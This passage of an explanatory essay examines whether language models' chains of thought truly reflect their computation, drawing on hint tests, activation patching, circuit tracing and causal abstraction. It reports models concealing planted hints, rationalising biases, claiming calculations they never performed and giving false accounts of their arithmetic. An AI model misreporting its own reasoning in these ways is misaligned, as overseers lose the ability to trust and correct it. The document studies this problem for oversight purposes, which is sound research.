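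This test is closer to a test of truth, since it can show that the network relies on what a sentence says even when the answer doesn't depend on the sentence being written. It doesn't test dependence on the text, because the copy answers without any written reasoning. The test is weaker for steps that just state the conclusion, because making a model less likely to write "so the answer is B" could easily make it less likely to answer B, however it reached that answer. In an example from Tutek and colleagues, a step that stated the answer was among those that mattered.

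They also asked people to rate how strongly each step supported the model's answer. These ratings correlated at only 0.15 with how far unlearning the step lowered the answer's probability. Readers therefore have little reason to think the model relied on the sentence they find most convincing in a chain of thought.

### Interventions with a known target

Most of these tests record only whether the answer changed, but any sufficiently disruptive edit could change it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) built a task in which each intervention should produce one particular new answer.

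They gave the model a list of facts about made-up names. An item of this kind might say that the guide of Tolmi is Grunkum, the rival of Grunkum is Vesp, and the rival of Darrol is Ponti. The question is who the rival of Tolmi's guide is, and the model has to write each intermediate name before its answer, so it writes "Grunkum" and then "Vesp". The researchers then proceed as follows:

1. They change one fact, so that Tolmi's guide is Darrol, and run the model again. It now writes "Darrol" as its first step.
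2. They record the activations at the word "Darrol".
3. They return to the original run and put those activations in place of the ones at "Grunkum". The text still says "Grunkum".
4. They let the model continue. If it answers "Ponti", the step was load-bearing.

"Ponti" is much more informative than any other wrong answer, because the model should output it if it takes the name from that step and looks up the rival. This is activation patching with a specific output predicted in advance. In Mayo's terms, the test is fairly severe, since the model would rarely produce that exact name if it ignored the step.

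Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched its answer to the predicted name in 76.9% of 851 interventions. Inserting the same activations at a random place in the text produced the switch about 11% of the time, and inserting them after the answer never did.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran the usual behavioural test on the same items. They changed the written word "Grunkum" to "Darrol" and let the model continue, which produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. On matched items, editing the word switched the answer 11.4 percentage points more often than changing the activations. In 111 cases only editing the word switched the answer, and in 14 cases only changing the activations did. The gap was 20.2 points on two-step questions, the easiest, and 6.6 points on six-step questions.

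They conclude that text editing overstates how often the answer depends on the written steps. That may be partly right, since a model might follow a visible edit where it would otherwise have relied on something else. But patching can also miss real dependence. The researchers replaced activations at one layer at a time, so later words could still draw on the original name from earlier layers. Even when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer switched only 83% of the time, less often than after a simple text edit. Some of the 11 points may therefore come from the limits of patching.

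Results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B don't fit neatly with the idea that harder tasks make a model depend more on its written steps. Its rate fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. Difficulty alone evidently doesn't guarantee that a model uses what it writes. This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from two small models in one family, and the made-up lookups they were tested on are very different from medical questions.

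### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another group of tests checks whether the reasoning mentions something that researchers know influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on the next question. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their reasoning supported the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, an essay on this early work, points out that the question must have affected the answer by some route other than the written reasoning, because otherwise a cue that left no trace in the reasoning couldn't have changed the answer.

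Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They planted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A or code that appears to contain the answer key. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training made models exploit such hints more often, the models mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases.

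Young ran the same six kinds of hint on twelve open-weight reasoning models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers, which matters for people who see only the final text.

Disclosure rates determine how much a reader can infer when the reasoning doesn't mention an influence. Suppose a doctor thinks there is an even chance that the note influenced a rating, and the reasoning doesn't mention the note. Assume also that the model never mentions a note it didn't use. If it discloses 25% of influences, the omission is 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 times as likely if the note had no influence as if it had some, and the doctor's belief that it had none rises from 0.50 to only 0.57. If it discloses 89.9%, the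 omission is 9.9 times as likely, and the belief rises to 0.91.

Anthropic wrote in documents for several 2025 models that these models no longer followed hints often enough for this test to work, and Mayne and colleagues developed a different measure for the same reason. *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a 2026 report on experiments that people designed and an automated system at Redwood Research ran, found otherwise. All thirty models it covers still followed hints, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, though newer Claude models did so less often than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that most often followed wrong hints, but they rarely mentioned the hints. However, the researchers could see only a summary of the newest commercial models' reasoning, which may have left out such mentions.

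All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Some of that gap comes from how the researchers counted. They gave correct hints only on questions that a model had first got wrong, but models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. When a model did so without mentioning the hint, the test wrongly counted the hint as an undisclosed influence. When the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes answer unaided, the gap fell to 19 points.

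Whether reasoning "acknowledges" a hint is also a matter of judgement. In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1 worked through a question of contract law, chose option B, and wrote that the data attached to the question also gave B, "so that confirms". Claude 3 Opus classified this as an honest disclosure, while Claude Opus 4.8 classified the answer as reached without the hint. The Redwood report found a disclosure rate for DeepSeek-R1 close to the published one when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, and a much higher rate with Claude Opus 4.8. A single disclosure rate is therefore of little use unless the reader knows who or what did the judging.

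### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Planted hints are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden influences in ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents and often answered no again. It said no in 99% of runs on the first question and 63% on the reversed one.

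Either chain of thought would look fine by itself. Together they suggest a leaning towards "no" that neither mentions.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 such pairs, collecting ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other, and if the error matched the model's general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. The unfaithful share was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates are much lower than those for undisclosed hints, but the two can't be compared directly, because a hint test counts only cases where the influence changed the answer, while these percentages are shares of all pairs.

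Some of the contradictions might arise because the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls, and those facts then lead to the answer. If a model recalls one release date for a film in one run and another in the next, each chain of thought could be a true account of its own run. Arcuschin and colleagues think this doesn't explain most of the pattern, partly because they could detect some of the leaning in the activations before the model wrote any reasoning. It also doesn't explain the river example, where the model had the right locations both times but changed its standard.

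### What an omission proves

In a paper first released in 2025, Barez and colleagues argue from results like these that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. They consider a chain faithful only if its steps affect the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the steps, the chain includes every important cause, and the reasoning is sound. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain reflects the model's real computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

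The soundness condition doesn't belong with the others, because a faithful explanation can describe bad reasoning, as with the epilepsy model. Barez and colleagues partly concede this, since they also write that soundness isn't strictly required.

The disputed condition is that the chain include every important cause. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a test based on hints can't distinguish an incomplete explanation from a false one. A network does many things at once, so any readable account has to leave most of them out.

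Craver calls an account of this kind a mechanism sketch, which describes some parts and activities but leaves gaps for later work to fill. Zamecnik's scheme for protein synthesis was a good sketch because biologists could add the missing step and keep the rest. Watson's scheme couldn't be repaired by adding to it, because the holes it proposed didn't exist.

The same check, adding the missing influence and seeing whether the rest is still true, works for a chain of thought. Suppose a model writes that option A conflicts with a known fact and option B doesn't, then chooses B without mentioning that a professor had suggested it. If the conflict counted against A in the model's decision, the reasoning is true but incomplete. If the model would have found some objection to whichever option the professor hadn't suggested, then "I chose B because A conflicts with a fact" is false, and it would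 still be false if the model had mentioned the professor.

Barez and colleagues themselves make a similar distinction. They call reasoning that leaves out a mental shortcut "lossy, not false", but class reasoning that rationalises a planted bias as actively misleading. So the disagreement is largely about which description fits cases where a model leaves out a hint.

Zaman and Srivastava offer three kinds of evidence that many of those cases are merely incomplete. Chains of thought that failed the hint test often passed other tests. In many settings, replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases. For one Llama model, the unlearning test found at least one faithful step in at least half of the cases where it could be applied. The result with dots is weak support because it measures whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is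 true.

They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. If a model omits a hint only for brevity, they argue, some of its attempts should mention it. From n samples that followed the hint, of which c mention it, they estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts does so:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the hint about the professor, this chance came close to 0.9 for a small Gemma model at sixteen attempts. That sounds reassuring, but a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would get there too, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Someone who reads a single chain of thought would then miss the influence 87% of the time. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, more attempts hardly helped the smaller models.

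The best of their evidence separates the routes by which a hint affects the answer. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model writes for it, and let x_h and c_h be the question with the hint and the reasoning the model writes then. If p_h is the probability of the hinted answer, the average effects are

direct effect = p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)

indirect effect = p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect comes from keeping the original question and swapping in reasoning that the model wrote under the hint's influence but that doesn't mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the written reasoning carried part of the hint's influence on the answer.

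This shows that the answer depends on the written reasoning, but not that the reasoning is true. Text that a model slanted towards the professor's answer would also make that answer more probable. The false sentence about "going only by the figures" would have an indirect effect too. Zaman and Srivastava also report that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and those findings held.

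### Reasoning that a model has to write down

Hints like the professor's remark are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. But Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that when a task is too hard for a model to do without written steps, the text is part of the computation.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen model maths problems they couldn't solve unaided, along with clues of varying difficulty. One clue was a record of a software change that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. METR measured how often a model could solve each clue without written reasoning. It then looked at 21,272 runs in which the model used a clue that it couldn't have solved without written reasoning. In just three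 of them, the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

METR deliberately used a relaxed standard. Models often still didn't say that they had used a clue, even a hard one. In one of METR's illustrations, a model's chain of thought claims that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and gives the answer. This meets the standard because it includes every step of the calculation, even though it gives a false account of where the calculation came from. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may have made them more open about doing so.

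Even so, the result is strong evidence that when a model needs to write out a calculation, the calculation usually appears in the text. It doesn't cover the model's reasons for doing the calculation, or claims of work that the text doesn't show. Arcuschin and colleagues found such a claim in a proof by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model had to find every whole number n for which an equation has a solution. It tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" no larger n works either. The conclusion was correct, but the proof has a large gap where the examination should be, and nobody can tell from the text whether the claim is false or the model did the examination without writing it down.

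Tasks that need written reasoning today may not need it later. Mayne and colleagues expect more capable models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would leave more chains of thought that don't cause the answer. Many practical tasks already don't need written reasoning. The heart-disease model, for example, can rate a patient immediately from a few figures, so it doesn't have to write down whether it calculated the rating or recalled it.

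## Evidence from inside the model

If the heart-disease model writes nothing about whether it calculated a rating or recalled it, researchers have to look at its activations. But a network can contain information it never uses, so they also have to change some activations partway through a run and see whether the answer changes.

### Activation patching

To see how activation patching works, suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and researchers want to know where in the network it represents the state. They take these steps:

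1. They run the model on a "clean" prompt about Oakland and save its activations. It answers "Sacramento".
2. They run it on a "corrupted" prompt, which is the same except that it mentions Dallas. It answers "Austin".
3. They run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activations at one place in the network with the saved ones. The network computes everything after that place as usual.
4. They measure how far the answer has moved towards "Sacramento", and then try other places.

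Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, measure this movement with a ratio:

recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

M is the network's score for the answer of interest minus its highest score for any other answer. If M for "Sacramento" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

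A high recovery shows that the saved activations were enough to shift the answer, but the network may not need them, because other activations might have the same effect. To test whether it does, researchers remove them from a normal run, for example by setting them to zero, as Yavuz did with neurons that affected answers about capital cities.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested whether the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or had simply memorised the sentence. They replaced the activations that represented Texas with activations for California, taken from the same prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", so its answer depended on a step that it never wrote down.

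They also found signs of a shortcut operating alongside the two steps. The heart-disease model could likewise both calculate a rating and recall it in the same run, in which case neither explanation would be complete.

### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that a place in the network matters without showing what the network does there. To find out what it does, researchers need a hypothesis about the network's steps and a prediction for each swap. A simple step-by-step description is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network's internal states.

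Suppose researchers hypothesize that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, by first computing s = a + b and then adding c. They pick out the activations that supposedly hold s and run the network on 2 + 3 + 4, where s should be 5. They then replace those activations with the ones from a run on 5 + 1 + 7, where s should be 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now add 4 to 6 and answer 10. The correct answers to the two sums are 9 and 13, so the network would be unlikely to answer 10 by accident.

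However, a network that adds b and c first would also answer 10 if the chosen activations held b + c. They would bring over 1 + 7 = 8, and the network would add 2. Taking the activations from 5 + 1 + 2 instead separates the two hypotheses:

| What the activations hold | Answer with activations from 5 + 1 + 7 | Answer with activations from 5 + 1 + 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 10 | 10 |
| b + c | 10 | 5 |
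| The final total | 13 | 8 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. In simplified notation, the test that Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe is whether

N(x, h ← h(x′)) = A(x, s ← s(x′))

The left side is the network's answer to input x after researchers replace the activations h with those from input x′. The right side is the algorithm's answer after the matching change to its variable s. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two sides agree. A score of 100% means the algorithm predicted the result of every swap in the test.

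### How Claude added 36 and 59

Causal abstraction needs a hypothesis to test, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for finding one. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a "replacement model" to imitate large parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million artificial neurons called features. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, and only about 235 are active on an average token.

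For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the answer. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the strength of its connection to t on that prompt. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change the corresponding activations in Claude itself.

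They used this method to find out how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing any working. To learn what each feature did, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums activated it. They found two main paths that run in parallel:

- **Rough size:** features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

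Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. This extra step is useful because a feature can detect "the sum is 5" from table entries, but not directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up the contributions of its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If a feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the two pairs of sums contain the same numbers and so have the same combined contributions. Neither 1 + 3 nor 2 + 4 equals 5.

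The researchers then suppressed groups of features in Claude by reversing their values. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the rough-size path but not the last-digit path. Suppressing the "6 + 9" feature spread Claude's answers over a range of about five numbers.

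The exact digits are harder to interpret. The answer 98 would fit Claude looking up 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have made it look up 6 + 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to take such number patterns too seriously.

The "6 + 9" feature was also active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude could predict the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This makes it much less likely that the feature is specific to one artificial prompt.

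### "Carried the 1"

The researchers also asked Claude for the sum in a conversation, then asked how it got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. The researchers had traced the answer that Claude was explaining, and its graph contained the same kinds of features as before.

Claude's explanation is partly right, since the last-digit path does combine 6 and 9. But the researchers found a lookup that gives a last digit of 5, and no carrying step after it. The rest of the answer came from adding numbers near 36 and 60, whereas Claude said it added 3, 5 and 1.

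The answer 98 is consistent with carrying, because schoolbook addition would also give 98 if suppressing the 6 made Claude treat 36 as 39. The result of suppressing the "6 + 9" feature is more informative. A person who had worked out the tens digit but lost the last one would know only that the answer was between 90 and 99. Claude's answers covered a narrower range, which better fits a rough estimate of the whole sum.

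Claude's account is therefore a how-possibly explanation. Carrying is a real procedure that gives 95, and a network could use it. Someone who saw only the conversation would have no reason to doubt that Claude had used it, but the evidence from inside the model supports a different explanation of how Claude reached the answer.

Craver makes a similar point with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. Because log a + log b = log ab, sliding one stick along the other adds two lengths and so multiplies two numbers. The sticks can reproduce people's skill at multiplication, but most people don't multiply that way. Claude is like someone who uses the sticks and, when asked for the working, writes out long multiplication, which is correct but isn't how they got the answer.

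Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that adjusted the network until its answers were right.

The same research found that some written reasoning did match the model's internal computation. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

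The backwards reasoning is stronger evidence of a false explanation than the missing cosine calculation, because the researchers found a process that differed from the one Claude described. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts, so Claude could have calculated the cosine in the part the method missed.

### Checking longer reasoning

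Anthropic also reports that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. That is far too slow for long chains of thought, and in 2026 researchers tried to automate the comparison.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector of unfaithful reasoning for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each sentence of the reasoning, it picks out the tokens where the model was uncertain and a different token would have changed what followed. It traces a small circuit for those tokens and compresses it into a list of numbers. It then compares the sequence of these lists with a second sequence, made from the model's average activations while processing each sentence. The further apart the two sequences are, the more likely the detector is to classify the reasoning as unfaithful.

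The researchers tested it on chains of thought about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology, which people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Its accuracy ranged from 69% to 78% across subjects. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful chains it caught with the share of flagged chains that were actually unfaithful, ranged from about 61% to 80%. A language model that judged only the text was 53% to 74% accurate and came fairly close on some subjects.

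These figures measure agreement with human labels, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human graders applies here too. Shen and colleagues also used the labels to train the detector to give small distances to chains labelled faithful and large ones to chains labelled unfaithful. A large distance therefore means that a chain resembles those people labelled unfaithful, but not necessarily that its text differs from the model's computation.

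The detector does not seem to have learned to recognise such disagreement in general, because it worked on only some new subjects. When the researchers trained it on algebra and tested it on another subject, or the reverse, its F1 score was usually less than half of what it scored when trained on the subject it was tested on. For now, it is better suited to choosing which chains a person should examine than to deciding whether they are true.

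Dura and colleagues asked which parts of a network make written reasoning useful. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 word problems from the SVAMP dataset. In the clean run, the prompt included an example with step-by-step reasoning, so the model reasoned in writing. In the corrupted run, the example gave only an answer, and the model also gave only an answer.

The researchers copied the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from each token of the written reasoning into the corrupted run, just after "The answer is". Copying one head at a time did little, but copying a selected set of heads together made the model's predictions much more like those of the clean run. Copying random numbers into heads did not have this effect. Activations from a different problem's reasoning also helped, but less, so the heads seem to carry something besides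 the numbers in a particular problem.

They then set groups of heads to zero and measured the percentage of problems that the model solved:

| Heads set to zero | With written reasoning | Direct answer | Bare sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.6 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| The selected heads | 0.0 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Heads chosen for their response to random numbers | 12.5 | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| Heads chosen at random | 37.5 | 15.6 | 34.4 |

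Heads chosen because they reacted strongly to random numbers were nearly as important as the selected heads, whose removal caused the fall from 65.6% to zero, so some of the selected heads may be ones that the model can't function without. When the researchers removed the selected heads, the model sometimes mixed up the example with the question or failed to write "The answer is". Dura and colleagues therefore don't call the heads a pure reasoning circuit.

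Their experiment shows that the activations behind written reasoning affect the answer in this model. It doesn't test whether any sentence in that reasoning is true. To test that, researchers would need a prediction based on the sentence's content, like the predicted names in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patching experiment.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

The standard that Claude's explanation failed also applies to the researchers' explanations. A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour may be only one of many that do.

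*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests this on networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this in more than one way. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

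The researchers found 85 circuits in this one network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where each might be implemented. They found 159 that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

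When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the typical number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

These numbers overstate the problem for someone who only wants to know what the network did. The count treats the same algorithm in two places in the network as two incompatible explanations, though a hospital could often ignore that difference. The number of interpretations fell when the researchers trained a network on up to four tasks at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Language models do a huge number of tasks, so they may allow fewer interpretations. Nobody has shown this, and no one can list every circuit in a model of that size.

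The paper also considers whether uniqueness matters. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. An engineer who wants to control a network may likewise be satisfied with either of two circuits. But someone who wants to know whether a self-explanation is true needs to check whether all the surviving circuits support it. If one includes a carrying step and another doesn't, the explanation remains only a possibility.

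### A translation that can fit anything

In the example of 2 + 3 + 4, the researchers chose which activations held the first sum, s. In practice, a network may spread that number across many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a function that converts the activations into new variables, one of which is supposed to be s. They swap that variable's value and convert the result back into activations.

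Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend or fold them. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and some evidence suggests that networks represent certain concepts non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues proved that without the restriction, and given a few assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer can still lead to every possible answer, and that the network has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

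This is because activations that differ for every input also identify the input. A complicated enough map can use them to look up the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, like the codebook that produced *Hamlet*.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the other person. With a flexible map, it reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The researchers measured this on examples they hadn't used to train the map, so the map hadn't just memorised the answers.

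A perfect score with such a map is therefore no evidence that a trained model uses the algorithm, since the score would be just as high if it didn't. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, so a high score with a linear map does distinguish a trained network from a random one.

A simple map may miss information that the network uses, but a complex one may add information that the network doesn't have, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between them. Reporting an untrained network's score next to the trained network's would at least show how much of the trained network's score the map could have produced by itself.

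### What circuit tracing leaves out

Circuit tracing has a different weakness because its graph describes the replacement model rather than the original model. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced the activations it was meant to imitate with an average error of 21.7%. For a smaller language model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases.

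Ameisen and colleagues correct for this on each prompt by adding "error nodes", which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graph doesn't show where they come from. When the researchers gave Claude a request in scrambled spelling for malicious software, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why it refused.

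The method also doesn't explain the network's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, so it can miss the most important step. In one multiple-choice example, Claude was asked when the Second World War ended and correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because of a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how Claude identified 1945 as the right answer, because that happened through attention.

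Interventions on Claude itself reduce these worries but don't remove them. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and kept the range with the largest effect. Their technique also holds some layers fixed at the changed values, so certain effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph. This may be part of why the "near 92" features survived. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important check.

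The replacement model also predicted an intervention's effects less reliably in layers further from the intervention. One layer later, its activations changed in much the same direction as the original model's (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew over later layers. A graph may therefore show correctly which features affect others nearby but be wrong about what happens at the end of a long chain.

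Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The 36 + 59 case is good evidence about that sum and others like it, but it can't show how often Claude's explanations are false or whether researchers could trace the reasoning behind a medical rating.

### Arithmetic in other models

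Researchers can check a circuit by seeing whether other methods find something similar. Ameisen and colleagues compare their account of addition with two that researchers worked out in other language models.

Nikankin and colleagues studied the neurons that language models use for arithmetic and described them as a "bag of heuristics". Some neurons respond to the approximate size of the numbers or the result, and others respond to features such as the last digit. Each neuron makes certain answers more likely, and the right answer gets the most support.

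Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a model's activations for a number represent its size and its position on several circles, like clock faces. On a clock with ten hours, moving forward 9 hours from 6 ends at 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. They proposed that models add by doing this on several clocks at once and combining the results. When they kept only the parts of the activations that represent size and clock position, the models could still do much of the addition.

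In all three accounts, models combine approximate size with exact information about digits, and none of them involves carrying a one. The accounts differ on how a model gets the last digit. Ameisen and colleagues found entries in a lookup table, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found something closer to rotation. These could be different descriptions of the same computation, but some important features in Claude don't fit the rotation description, such as one for sums that start with 95.

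This agreement is useful evidence because a mistake in training the replacement model couldn't explain why researchers who looked at neurons found the same general pattern. However, the other groups studied other models, so their results make the account of Claude more credible but don't test it directly.

### When a circuit is only a possible explanation

The explanation of 36 + 59 meets much of Craver's checklist:

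| Requirement | Evidence for the two paths | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phenomenon | Researchers recorded the features' responses to all 10,000 sums and to other kinds of text | They report interventions on only a few examples |
| Parts | The features respond consistently, and researchers can use them to change the answer | The features come from an imperfect replacement model |
| Activities | Suppressing one path mostly leaves the other intact | The results don't always match the predicted digits |
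| Organisation | The graph gives the order of the steps and shows where the paths join | It doesn't explain the attention patterns |

Arithmetic is an unusually easy case because researchers can run every two-digit sum and see exactly when a feature is active. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook the "6 + 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because they had looked only at examples of text that activated it. Researchers can't list every patient record, so a feature they label "high blood pressure" after reading a few dozen records could easily turn out to represent old age or a visit to a cardiologist.

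Suppose a team traces the heart-disease model and finds a circuit in which features for a textbook case lead to "high". If the team has only drawn the graph, the circuit is a how-possibly explanation, like the model's own account. It is still only a how-possibly explanation if a circuit that calculates the rating would pass the same tests, or if the team used a map so flexible that it could find the textbook case in an untrained network. For stronger evidence, the team has to intervene on the original model, for example by replacing the activations for the textbook case with those for a low-risk case while leaving the patient's figures unchanged. The rating should then be low if the model relied on recall, but not if it calculated the rating.

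A circuit can also be a how-actually explanation at one level of detail and a how-possibly explanation at another. The evidence that Claude combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit is strong enough to reject its claim that it carried the one, but not yet strong enough to settle whether "looking up 6 + 9 in a table" is the best description of how it got the 5.

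## What an overseer needs before acting on an explanation

An overseer rarely has the time or access to find out exactly how a model reached an answer, but still has to decide whether to act on the model's explanation. How much evidence the overseer needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose the heart-disease model says that it works out its ratings from the figures in each record, and a hospital has to decide whether to keep using it. If the explanation is true, keeping the model gains the hospital an amount B compared with switching it off. If the explanation is false and the model is recalling an outdated textbook, keeping it loses L, because some patients get the wrong treatment. Let p be the probability that the explanation is true. The expected gain from keeping the model is

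pB − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if

p > L / (L + B)

If L and B are equal, the explanation only has to be more likely true than false. If L = 99B, the hospital should keep the model only if p is above 0.99.

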